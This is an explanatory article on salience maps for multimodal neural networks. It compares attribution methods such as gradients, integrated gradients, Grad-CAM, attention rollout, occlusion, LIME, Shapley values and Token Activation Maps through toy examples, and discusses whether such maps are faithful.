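# Salience explanations for multimodal neural networks, and whether interpretability costs accuracy

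## What is a salience explanation, and what is a multimodal network?

A salience explanation is a display that marks the parts of an input, such as words in a text, moments in a recording, or regions in a picture, that supposedly drove a neural network's prediction. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. A network of useful size has millions of weights or more, and nobody can learn from reading them why a particular input led to a particular output. Salience explanations are meant to explain the output in terms of the input instead.

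A salience map gives each unit of a model's input a score, called an attribution, which people read as that unit's importance to the prediction. *Video Influencers* (Rajaram and Manchanda, 2020) describes a system that predicts how viewers will react to a YouTube video, built from the first 30 seconds of 1,620 videos. Its inputs are the transcript, the soundtrack, five still frames, the title and basic facts such as the video's length. Its outputs include the sentiment of the comments and engagement, measured as comments per view. The paper shows salience maps for several kinds of input. In the transcript of a technology video with a predicted sentiment of "not positive", the word "iphone" has darker shading than most of its neighbours. In the soundtrack of a travel video, the dark squares mark moments with music and no speech. In the frames of a gaming video, the pixels that show people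 are brightest.

A modality is a type of input, such as text, audio or images, and a multimodal network makes one prediction from two or more modalities. *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues, 2023) uses "multimodal" more broadly, to include, for example, an image classifier whose explanation is a sentence. But most of the added difficulties it lists concern the inputs: working out which modality mattered most, which features mattered within it, and what the network did when it combined the modalities.

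### How a video becomes numbers

A neural network does arithmetic, so every modality must first be converted into lists of numbers. This conversion limits what a salience map can show, because the map can only score the resulting units.

Text is the simplest case. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The text network that Rajaram and Manchanda used splits "YouTuber" into "youtube" and "r", and gives each token 768 numbers. A salience map of a transcript scores these tokens, so two parts of the same name can have different shades.

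An image arrives as numbers already. A frame of 270 by 480 pixels with three colour values each holds 388,800 of them. Older image networks slide small filters across the pixels. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the picture into square patches instead. A picture of height $H$ and width $W$ and patches of side $P$ give

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 gives 196. One learned multiplication turns each patch into an embedding, and from there on the network handles patches exactly as it would handle words. If a map scores patches, its real resolution is a grid of 14 by 14, however smooth the colours look on the screen.

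Sound takes more work because a recording is a list of air-pressure measurements (480,000 for 30 seconds at 16,000 a second), and single measurements mean very little. The usual solution is a spectrogram, a table with time along one side and frequency, or pitch, along the other. Each cell holds the strength of the sound at that time and frequency. To fill in the table, software takes a short window of the recording, typically 25 milliseconds, measures the strength of each frequency band, then moves forward 10 milliseconds and repeats. Most audio networks use "mel" spectrograms, which space the bands so that equal steps sound equal to a human ear. Rajaram and Manchanda used 64 bands, which gave a table of 2,998 by 64 for each clip.

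The same method works on a spectrogram because it is similar enough to a picture. The network in *AST* (2021), short for Audio Spectrogram Transformer, takes a spectrogram with 128 bands and cuts it into overlapping 16 by 16 patches, or 3,588 patches for 30 seconds of sound. Few people can look at a bright patch in a spectrogram and say what they would hear there, so someone has to trace the patch's score back to a time and play the clip. Some designs make this easy, such as the one in *Multimodal Emergency Vehicle Classification via Audio-Visual Transformers and Knowledge Distillation* (2026), where each second of sound corresponds to exactly 80 consecutive tokens.

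The network's encoder takes these first embeddings, one list of numbers per token, and returns a new list for each token that also reflects the context. The word "bark" starts out with the same numbers in every sentence but leaves the encoder with different ones depending on whether "dog" or "tree" appears nearby. This is very useful for prediction, but it makes explanation harder. The position that began as "bark" now also carries information from "dog", so a high score on that position is no longer quite a score on that word. Newer models can make it even harder to match a score to a single piece of the input. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes a model that runs image patches and audio through one shared encoder and then merges neighbouring tokens, so that one token stands for several patches.

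### Where the modalities meet

Fusion is the step at which a network combines what it has computed from each modality. Joshi, Walambe and Kotecha (2021) give the traditional division in *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets*. Early fusion joins the inputs, or simple features of them, before the main processing. Late fusion uses a separate network for each modality and combines their final predictions by a rule such as averaging or majority vote. Middle fusion, which they call "hybrid", uses separate encoders to produce an intermediate result for each modality, then combines and processes these results in shared layers.

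The influencer system is a clean case of late fusion. Separate networks for text, sound and images each predict the outcome, and a linear regression weighs the predictions together. Leaving out the ordinary facts about the video, the last step has the form

$$\hat{y} = b + w_1\,\hat{y}_{\text{text}} + w_2\,\hat{y}_{\text{audio}} + w_3\,\hat{y}_{\text{image}}$$

and it has a consequence that is easy to miss. The words add the same amount to the final score whatever the picture shows. If a reviewer says "lovely build quality" over footage of a phone in two pieces, the joke exists only in the combination, and a sum of this kind has no place to put it. Middle and early fusion do. The price is that nobody can any longer read each modality's share off a coefficient.

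The meanings of these labels have changed. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses "late fusion" for a language model that receives the outputs of separate encoders through small adapter layers, which is middle fusion in the older scheme. It uses "mid-fusion" for models that feed encoder features into the inner layers of a joint network, and "early fusion" for a single network that handles every modality as tokens from the start. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) also uses "late" in roughly the newer sense. Across 457 models trained on images and text, it found no inherent advantage for late fusion, so keeping the modalities apart for longer did not improve accuracy, at least in those experiments.

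*OmniScope* (2026) describes a layout shared by many current models that take text, sound and video together: a vision encoder, an audio encoder, an adapter, and a language model that processes all the inputs together. The tokens enter in chronological order, with visual and audio tokens from the same short time window placed next to each other. A salience map for such a model has to cover one long sequence of mixed tokens.

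### Attention, logits and gradients

Three pieces of machinery come up in nearly every method for making a map. The best known is attention, the operation by which one position in a sequence draws on the others. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built a whole architecture on it, the transformer, and most of the models above are transformers. Each position produces three lists of numbers by learned multiplications: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the network multiplies its query with the key of every position, entry by entry, and adds up the products, which gives one matching score per position. It divides the scores by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, to keep them from growing too large. A function named softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the result is the sum of all the values, each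 multiplied by its weight. For all positions at once, with queries, keys and values stacked into tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V, \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

With three tokens and scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each weight measures only how much one position draws on another, so shading the three words by weight does not necessarily explain the model's output. If the first token's value is a list of zeros, for example, its weight of 0.67 contributes nothing. Vaswani and colleagues remarked that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", but there are also many weights to choose from. The encoder in their paper has six layers with eight parallel attention operations each, so a single sentence produces 48 different tables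 of weights.

At the other end of the network sits the logit, the raw score for a class before it becomes a probability. It can be any number. For a yes-or-no outcome such as positive sentiment, the sigmoid function does the conversion:

$$p = \frac{e^{x}}{1+e^{x}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a logit of 2 gives 88%, and a logit of 4 gives 98%. So a word that adds 2 to the logit raises the probability by 38 points if the rest of the input puts the logit at 0, but by only 10 points if the rest puts it at 2. Two salience maps of the same prediction can therefore differ just because one explains the logit and the other explains the probability.

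The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input number, giving the rate at which the output would change if that number changed slightly. The software that computes gradients with respect to the weights during training can also compute them with respect to the input with almost no extra computation, which largely explains their popularity. But a gradient only describes the effect of small changes. Suppose a logit equals $3a + b$, and for this input $a = 0$ and $b = 5$. The gradient is 3 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, yet the whole logit of 5 came from $b$. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates this with a car detector, where the gradient shows what would make the image more or less of a car, but most people want to know what makes it a car.

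### Before, after or during

Salience maps are only one way to make a prediction understandable. An analyst can instead choose the features by hand before training, such as seconds of speech, number of brand mentions, or the share of the frame that people take up. A simple model then has a readable coefficient for each feature, but it leaves out whatever the analyst did not think of, which can reduce accuracy. Rajaram and Manchanda point to earlier marketing studies in which networks that formed their own features predicted better.

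In post-hoc explanation, researchers first train the network on the raw data, then compute an explanation without changing the network. Rajaram and Manchanda call this "ex-post interpretation", and most salience maps are of this kind. A model that is interpretable by design doesn't need this second step, because its structure already lets a person follow how it reaches a prediction. A short decision tree is the standard example.

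Attention does not fit neatly into either category. Joshi and colleagues list it among the "intrinsic" methods, those that come with the model, while Rajaram and Manchanda, who added an attention layer to their audio network, treat reading the weights as a later step. Both descriptions are fair, but one still has to test whether the prediction depends on the weights in the way that the shading suggests.

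### One prediction, the whole model, and the world

A reader could draw three conclusions from the dark shading on the word "iphone". The first is that the model's prediction for this clip depended on that word. This is a local explanation, and a single map can support nothing broader. The second is that the model generally relies on brand names. This is a global description, which requires evidence from many inputs; Rajaram and Manchanda ran regressions over 324 videos that they had held out from training. The third, which a marketing department would like to draw, is that viewers will be happier if the influencer stops saying "iphone".

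That last claim is a causal claim about people, which even a good map of a model can't establish. Gadget reviews might attract grumpy commenters whether or not anyone names a brand, and the brand name might only indicate that the clip is a gadget review. The word would still be a valid predictor, and the map would correctly highlight it, but cutting it would change the network's prediction without making the comments any less grumpy. Rajaram and Manchanda say the relationships they found "do not guarantee causality" and need field experiments.

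### Faithful and plausible

A salience map can look right and still be wrong about the model. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model's prediction depends on, and plausible if it looks right to people.

Suppose a network answers questions about photographs. Someone uploads a picture of a banana and asks what colour it is. The network outputs "yellow", and the map shows a bright blob on the banana. Now swap the photograph for a plain grey rectangle and ask again. If the output is still "yellow", the word "banana" in the question did the work and the picture did none. The map was plausible and it was not faithful. (The blob need not be a bug. If the plotting software stretches every map so that the top score gets the brightest colour, a vanishingly small effect can light up the screen.)

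The banana example is invented, but Joshi and colleagues report that real models for vision and language exploit cues in the question and biases in the data, and depend very little on the image. They also warn that attention maps are not guaranteed to have explanatory power. A map can also look absurd and still be accurate. If a network relies on a photographer's watermark, a map that highlights the watermark is useful because it shows what the network is using. Asking people whether maps make sense will not separate these cases, since it measures plausibility.

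Two questions remain. The first is whether salience maps for multimodal networks are faithful. The second is whether interpreting a model after training avoids a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, as Rajaram and Manchanda claim for their influencer videos. A post-hoc map does not change the model, so it cannot make the model less accurate. But the claim also requires the maps to make the model more interpretable, and unfaithful maps would leave it just as opaque.

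## How is a salience map computed?

The numbers in a salience map measure different things depending on the method, so we need to know what they measure before we can ask whether the map is faithful. Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that all of them rest on assumptions. Each method requires a choice, such as what replaces an absent unit or which altered inputs count as close to the original, and a different choice gives a different map.

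A toy network makes this easy to see. Suppose a video gives two signs that it is about a phone: the word "phone" in the transcript, $t$, and a region of the picture that shows a phone, $v$. Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the network's output is

$$f(t,v)=\min(1,\;t+v)$$

Either cue alone brings the output to 1, and adding the other doesn't change it. Both cues are present in this video. The reference input, the neutral content that represents absence, is 0 for both. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used a network of this shape to show where popular methods go wrong. The word could reasonably get a credit of 0, one half or 1, and there is a standard method that gives each answer.

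### Gradients

The cheapest map is the gradient itself:

$$a_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Each pixel or token consists of several numbers, so the software combines their slopes into one score, for instance by adding up their absolute values. Many people first multiply each slope by its input value, because in a linear model this gives the coefficient times the feature, which is exactly what that feature added to the output. The method requires access to the network's weights, but it takes only one forward pass to compute the output and one backward pass to compute the slopes, however many units there are.

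In the toy network, the gradient is 0 for both cues because their sum is 2 and the output stopped rising at 1, so a slightly smaller $t$ makes no difference. The map would be blank even though the output is at its maximum. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simpler case with a single input, where the output climbs from 0 to 1 and then goes flat, so the input gets no credit. The paper reports that in practice this leads gradient maps to highlight irrelevant features.

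Their remedy is integrated gradients, which collects slopes all the way from the reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$a_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, the software makes a series of blends between the reference and the input, such as a photograph that brightens in 50 steps from pure black. It computes the gradient at each blend, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between input and reference. In the toy network, $t$ and $v$ rise from 0 to 1 together. The slope for each is 1 until their sum reaches 1, at the halfway point, and 0 after that. The average slope is 0.5, so the word and the image region each get 0.5.

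Those two scores add up to 1, which is how far the output rose between the reference and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that this holds in general, and call the property completeness:

$$\sum_i a_i=f(x)-f(x')$$

Completeness means that the scores are in the same units as the output. If the output is a logit, a score of 0.5 means a contribution of 0.5 to the logit. Completeness also provides a way to check the calculation, because if the scores don't add up to the expected total, more steps are needed. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The map therefore takes at least 20 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

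But completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. If the blends switched on the word first and the picture second, the scores would still add up to 1, but the word would get the full 1. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only single route that always gives equal scores to two inputs with the same role and the same values. That is a good reason to use it for anyone who wants symmetry, but the network itself doesn't determine the route.

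The method can still be useful. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, it gave credit to "how many" in numeric questions, as one would hope. It also gave credit to "charles" in a yes-or-no question, which pointed to an unwanted correlation.

DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar and colleagues, replaces the many steps with one backward pass. It compares each number inside the network with its value on the reference input, then passes the differences backward by fixed rules, so that the inputs' scores always add up to the difference in output. On the toy network, it also gives each input 0.5. But Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that compute the same function by different internal steps, and DeepLIFT gave the inputs different scores in each.

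Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, trades fine detail for a map of one chosen class. It works on convolutional networks, the older kind with sliding filters. The last of the filter layers produces a stack of feature maps, which are small grids that record where in the picture some feature appears. The software computes the slope of the class score $y^c$ for each cell of each feature map $A^k$, and averages over the map's $Z$ cells to get one weight per map:

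$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces negative totals with 0, which removes regions that count against the class:

$$L^c=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result is a 14 by 14 grid in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly describe, and the plotting software stretches it over the photograph. On a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covered only the cat and the map for "boxer" only the dog, whereas finer-grained gradient maps for the two classes were almost identical. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The score $y^c$ can be any output, so Selvaraju and colleagues also made maps for captions and for answers to questions about pictures. These maps cover only the picture, so the words of the question get no scores.

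### Attention

A transformer computes attention weights for every prediction, so mapping them takes almost no extra computation. The usual map shades each unit by the attention weight it receives in the last layer from the position the network uses to make its prediction.

But such a map leaves out the values that the weights multiply. Suppose two units have attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and values of 0.1 and 5. The first contributes $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ to the sum and the second contributes $0.1\times5=0.5$. The second unit supplies about 85% of the sum, but the map shades the first nine times as strongly.

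In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in BERT, a widely used text network. Each value in BERT is a vector (a list of numbers), so they measured the vector's length after multiplying it by its attention weight. The separator token that BERT puts at the end of each passage gets very large weights but contributes little, because its values tend to be small where its weights are large (rank correlation −0.69). Commas and full stops showed a weaker version of the same pattern. A map of the raw weights would therefore exaggerate the importance of separators and punctuation.

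Depth causes another problem, because by the last layer each position holds a mixture of many tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixture back to the input. Each transformer layer adds its result to what the position already held. Abnar and Zuidema therefore treat every position as half its old self and half what it draws from attention. With $W$ for the layer's attention weights, averaged over its parallel attention operations, and $I$ for a table in which each position draws only on itself, one layer becomes

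$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I$$

and rollout multiplies these tables together through all $L$ layers:

$$\tilde A=A_L\,A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

Suppose that in both layers of a two-layer network, the prediction position gives a weight of 0.8 to a word and 0.2 to itself, while the word gives all its weight to itself. After the halving, the prediction position takes 0.4 from the word in each layer and keeps 0.6 of what it had. Over two layers, the word's share is $0.4+0.6\times0.4=0.64$.

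Attention rollout takes a few matrix multiplications and no gradients. In a six-layer network that Abnar and Zuidema trained to predict whether a verb is singular or plural, final-layer rollout scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, against 0.29 for raw attention weights. Rollout had little advantage in a sentiment network, where its scores had a correlation of 0.13 with gradients, against 0.09 for raw weights.

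Rollout's formula also doesn't depend on the output class, so it gives the same map for "positive" and "negative". In models that generate text, each position can draw only on earlier ones, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that this would bias the scores toward the first tokens. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such a model and instead found large artefacts at the last two image patches.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, bring the output back in. Their method also handles cross-attention, in which the queries come from one modality and the keys and values from another, so that words draw on image patches or the reverse. They first multiply each attention weight by its gradient:

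$$\bar A=\mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A\odot A)^{+}\big]$$

Here $\nabla A$ holds the slope of the chosen output with respect to each attention weight, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, the plus sign replaces negative products with 0, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the parallel attention operations. In the example with weights 0.9 and 0.1, the slope for each weight is the value it multiplies, 0.1 and 5 respectively. The products are 0.09 and 0.5, which are the true contributions.

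From there, the method keeps four running tables of relevance. With $w$ for words and $p$ for patches, $R^{ww}$ records how much each word matters to each word, and $R^{wp}$ how much each patch matters to each word. $R^{pp}$ and $R^{pw}$ do the same for the patches. At the start a token matters only to itself, so $R^{ww}$ and $R^{pp}$ have ones on the diagonal and the cross-modal tables contain only zeros. Whenever words attend to words, the update is

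$$R^{ww}\leftarrow R^{ww}+\bar A\,R^{ww},\qquad R^{wp}\leftarrow R^{wp}+\bar A\,R^{wp}$$

The update to $R^{wp}$ is there because words may already carry information from the picture, and this spreads when the words mix. When words attend to patches, the update is

$$R^{wp}\leftarrow R^{wp}+(\bar R^{ww})^{T}\,\bar A\,\bar R^{pp},\qquad R^{ww}\leftarrow R^{ww}+\bar A\,R^{pw}$$

A bar over $R$ means that the table has been rescaled so that each token's own content counts as much as everything added from its context. The same rules apply with the modalities swapped. After the last layer, the software reads the row for the position used for the prediction. This row has one score per word in $R^{ww}$ and one per patch in $R^{wp}$. A network that places words and patches in a single sequence needs only one table and the first rule.

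All this takes one forward and one backward pass. But because the method multiplies by a gradient, it has the same weakness as the gradient: wherever the output is flat, as in the toy network, the slopes are 0, so every product is also 0.

### Removing parts of the input

Gradients and attention weights are available only to people who have the network's weights, and companies do not release those of many leading models. Anyone who can run a model can still hide part of the input and see what happens to the output. Occlusion does this with one unit at a time:

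$$a_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with unit $i$ replaced by reference content, such as a grey square over part of a picture. In the toy network, hiding the word leaves the image region in place and the output at 1, so the word scores 0. The region scores 0 for the same reason. Hiding both at once would take the output from 1 to 0, but occlusion never does that. The size of the squares matters too: if half of the phone sticks out from behind a square, that half may be enough to keep the output up.

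*RISE* (2018) describes a method that hides many regions together, at random. The software draws a coarse grid of kept and hidden cells, enlarges it to the size of the picture, shifts it by a random amount, and runs the network on what remains visible. It repeats this thousands of times. If one ignores the soft edges that come from the enlargement, the score has a simple reading, which *Explaining by Removing* (2020) derives: it is the mean output over all the masks $M$ that kept the unit,

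$$a_i=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x\odot M)\;\big|\;M_i=1\big]$$

In the toy network, the word and the image region each score 1, because the output is 1 whenever either is kept. If masks keep each unit half of the time, a third unit with no effect on the output would score 0.75, the average output over the four combinations of $t$ and $v$. A RISE map therefore has no natural zero, and only the differences between its scores are meaningful. RISE is also slow. *AnswerMap* (2026) reports 4,000 to 8,000 runs of the network per map, compared with 65 for occlusion on an 8 by 8 grid.

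LIME uses random masks as well, but fits a simple model to the results. Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, describe the procedure as they extend it to multimodal inputs. The software divides the input into units such as words and small image regions, then draws $N$ masks, each a list $z$ of ones (keep) and zeros (hide). It runs the network on every masked input and gives each result a weight $\pi$ that shrinks as the mask hides more. Finally it looks for the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

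$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\pi_n\Big(f(x_{z_n})-\beta_0-\sum_j\beta_j z_{nj}\Big)^2$$

usually with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. The coefficients are the map. LEMON changes the penalty so that the same fit also yields a score for each modality.

The weights $\pi$ can determine the coefficients. With equal weights on the four possible masks of the toy network, each cue gets a coefficient of 0.5. If the full input has a weight of 1, the inputs with one cue hidden 0.5 each, and the empty input 0.1, the coefficients drop to 0.2. As the weight on the empty input approaches zero, the coefficients also approach zero, the value occlusion gives. The network is the same throughout, and only the definition of "near" changes. Sundararajan and colleagues make the general point that LIME may never leave a flat region of the function.

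Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Start from the reference input, switch the units on one by one in some order, and note how far the output rises at each unit's turn. A unit's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ units, $S$ is a set of units already switched on, and $v(S)$ is the output with only those units on. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in $S$ come before unit $i$. The toy network has two possible orders. The word raises the output by 1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so its average contribution is 0.5, and the image region's is the same.

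Integrated gradients also gave 0.5 each, but it does not always agree with Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with input values of 1 and 3 and a reference of 0. Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the smaller input, because that input determines the output all along the straight line from the reference. Shapley values split the output evenly, because neither input raises it above 0 unless the other is present. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

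The number of sets $S$ doubles with each added unit, so 20 units give more than a million sets. For a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, even a single order takes 10,000 runs. Software therefore samples orders or groups pixels into larger units. *AtMan* puts SHAP, a family of Shapley approximations, and LIME at several hundred thousand runs on large language models and calls both impractical there.

The formula also doesn't define what it means for only the units in $S$ to be present. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two common answers: fill the hidden units with reference content, or average over their probable content given the visible units. Suppose that half of all videos have both the word and the picture of a phone, the other half have neither, and a network uses only the word. If the software fills in zeros for a video with a phone, the word gets 1 and the picture gets 0. If it averages over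 probable content, the visible picture implies the hidden word, so each gets 0.25 even though the network doesn't use the picture.

### Why the answers differ

The same word in the same video now has scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. All three are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. The difference is easier to see by comparison with a second toy network, whose output, $t\times v$, is 1 only if the word and the image region are both present, as with a joke that needs its picture.

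| Method | What a unit's score measures | Either cue suffices: $\min(1,t+v)$ | Only both together work: $t\times v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Effect of a tiny change in the unit | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | Loss when only this unit goes missing | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the rise along a straight line from the reference | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | Average gain from adding the unit, over all orders | 0.5 | 0.5 |
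| RISE (masks keep half of the units) | Average output when the unit stays | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unit shown alone | Output without any of the other units | 1 | 0 |

Occlusion tests whether a unit is necessary for the output when everything else is present. Showing the unit alone tests whether it is sufficient to produce the output. In the first network, either cue is sufficient, so neither is necessary. The second network requires both cues. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each cue 0.5 in both cases, so their scores can't distinguish the two networks. This matters for multimodal networks because words and pictures often carry the same information.

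The right score depends on what it is used for. An editor who wants to know whether cutting one word would change the prediction needs occlusion, and a score of 0 is the correct answer. The same 0 would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the network can work from the picture alone.

*AnswerMap* describes a way to map sufficiency cheaply. The software cuts a picture into $K$ rows and $K$ columns and shows each strip by itself to a vision-language model, with a yes-or-no question about whether the thing in the query is in that strip. The score of a cell is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability of "yes" for its column:

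$$M_{ij}=p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{col}}$$

An 8 by 8 map takes 16 runs and no access to the weights, so the method can work through a commercial interface that returns probabilities. However, multiplying the row and column scores can highlight empty areas. If one phone is in the top left corner and another is in the bottom right, two rows and two columns get a "yes", so the map highlights all four corners. The question about the strips also differs from the user's original question, so a strip can get a "yes" for containing the object even if it played no part in the original answer.

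Methods often disagree in practice too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They want researchers to publish every map with its reference input, its definition of absence and the other choices behind it, which seems like a reasonable minimum.

### Models that write text one token at a time

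All the methods so far explain a single number, such as the score of a class. A vision-language model that writes a description produces a long series of outputs, and each new token depends on the image and prompt, $x$, and on everything the model has already written:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}p(y_k\mid x,\;y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})$$

One can still choose a single number to explain, such as the log-probability of the word "fork" given the text before it. But the earlier text is now also an input, and it interferes with the map.

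*Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a caption that mentions a plate and then a fork. An ordinary salience map for "fork" also highlights the plate. The paper's method, the Token Activation Map, computes a raw map for every token, then subtracts what the earlier tokens probably account for.

To get the raw map, the software takes the final list of numbers at each image patch, $h_p$, and multiplies it with the output weights for the word in question, $u_k$:

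$$A_k(p)=\max(0,\;h_p\cdot u_k)$$

These are the weights that turn a final list into the logit of that word, so the map shows how strongly each patch would point to "fork" if it were the position choosing the next word. Next, the software estimates the interference $E_k$ as a weighted average of the raw maps of all earlier tokens, including those in the prompt:

$$E_k=\sum_{j<k}\frac{r_{kj}}{\sum_{m<k} r_{km}}\,A_j$$

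The relevance $r_{kj}$ comes from the same multiplication, applied to the final list at the earlier text token $j$. It is 0 if token $j$ is the same word as token $k$, so that a second "fork" does not erase itself. The software then uses a least-squares fit to find the scale $s$ that brings $sE_k$ closest to $A_k$, and subtracts $sE_k$ from $A_k$.

Suppose a picture has three patches, showing a plate, a fork and bare tablecloth. The raw map for "fork" is (3, 4, 0) and the interference, mostly from "plate", is (2, 1, 0). The best scale for the interference is 2, and subtracting the scaled interference from the raw map leaves (−1, 2, 0). Replacing the negative number with 0 gives (0, 2, 0), so only the fork remains. In a real map, a filter also removes isolated bright specks by sorting the nine values in each 3 by 3 window and averaging them, with the most weight on those near the median.

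The method needs access to the model's internals but no extra runs. Li and colleagues call the subtraction estimated causal inference, which overstates what it does. It assumes that whatever the map for "fork" shares with the map for "plate" is contamination. If the model recognised the fork partly because it lay beside a plate, the subtraction removes real evidence. More seriously, the raw map shows where the picture resembles the word, but not whether the model used that part of the picture to choose the word. In a standard transformer, the word's logit comes from the final list at the last text position, which drew on the image patches in earlier layers. The final lists at the patches play no part in choosing that word. Li and colleagues tested plausibility by comparing the maps with outlines of objects. They argue that tests of faithfulness fail when hiding part of an image changes the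 model's text.

Others have built on the method. *Explaining Multimodal LLMs via Intra-Modal Token Interactions* (2025) combines maps from several image resolutions and uses its own procedure to suppress irrelevant context. In *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps*, Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues (2026) applied the Token Activation Map to descriptions of 1,000 well-known paintings. The maps were slightly more concentrated for visible objects than for moods. The brightest tenth of the patches held 30% of the total for objects and 26% for moods.

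Models that write out their reasoning before they answer need a different approach. Suppose a model is given a photograph of a police officer, writes a sentence about a badge, and then answers a question about the officer's job. If someone keeps the written text fixed and hides the cap with the badge on it, the answer may barely change, because the word "badge" is still there. The model's own text plays the same role here as the spare cue in the toy network.

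Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, follow the influence of image patches through the intermediate text. Their method first scores how much each token $i$ contributes directly to each later token $j$:

$$W_{ij}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\Big[\sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{(\ell,h)}\,\big\langle \tilde f_i^{(\ell,h)},\,\Delta_j^{(\ell)}\big\rangle\Big]_+}{\big\lVert\Delta_j^{(\ell)}\big\rVert}$$

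For each layer $\ell$ and each parallel attention operation $h$, $\alpha_{ji}$ is the attention weight and $\tilde f_i$ is token $i$'s value (the information it passes on) minus the average for its modality. $\Delta_j$ is the total change that attention makes at token $j$. The angle brackets measure how closely the contribution points in the same direction as that change, and the plus sign again removes negative values. Unlike a map of raw attention, this map uses the value as well as the weight.

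The next step adds up all the routes from one token to another. If $\hat W$ is the table $W$ divided by its largest entry, then $\hat W^2$ covers the routes with one stop on the way, $\hat W^3$ those with two stops, and so on. A factor $\gamma$ sets how much longer routes count. Influence only runs forward in the text, so the series ends, and the total has an exact formula:

$$R=\gamma\hat W+\gamma^2\hat W^2+\gamma^3\hat W^3+\dots=(I-\gamma\hat W)^{-1}-I$$

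Suppose the cap scores 0.1 for its direct contribution to the answer and 0.5 for its contribution to "badge", and "badge" scores 0.8 for its contribution to the answer. With $\gamma=1$, the cap's total is $0.1+0.5\times0.8=0.5$, five times its direct score. Yuan and colleagues report an example with an officer's cap in which a relevant patch ranked 164th of 176 by direct contribution, 51st along the single strongest route, and 2nd when they added up all the routes.

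The method scores each token by multiplying its total influence on the chosen part of the answer by one plus the influence that reached it from earlier tokens. It then rescales the image scores so that the balance between image and text matches the effect of masking each entire modality. The calculation took about a quarter of a second on the model that Yuan and colleagues tested. Explaining a whole response took hardly longer than explaining one phrase, because the method uses the same table for every token.

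Multiplying scores along a route assumes, as attention rollout does, that a token passes on a representative sample of the information it received. But the word "badge" might take its meaning from the cap and pass little more to the answer than its grammatical role as a noun, and the formula would still credit the cap.

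## How do the maps differ for text, images and audio?

Making a salience map requires choosing which units to score and, for most methods, what to put in place of a removed unit. The finished map doesn't show either choice. The options differ between text, images and audio because words come one at a time, objects in a photograph cover one another, and simultaneous sounds add together.

### Words and pieces of words

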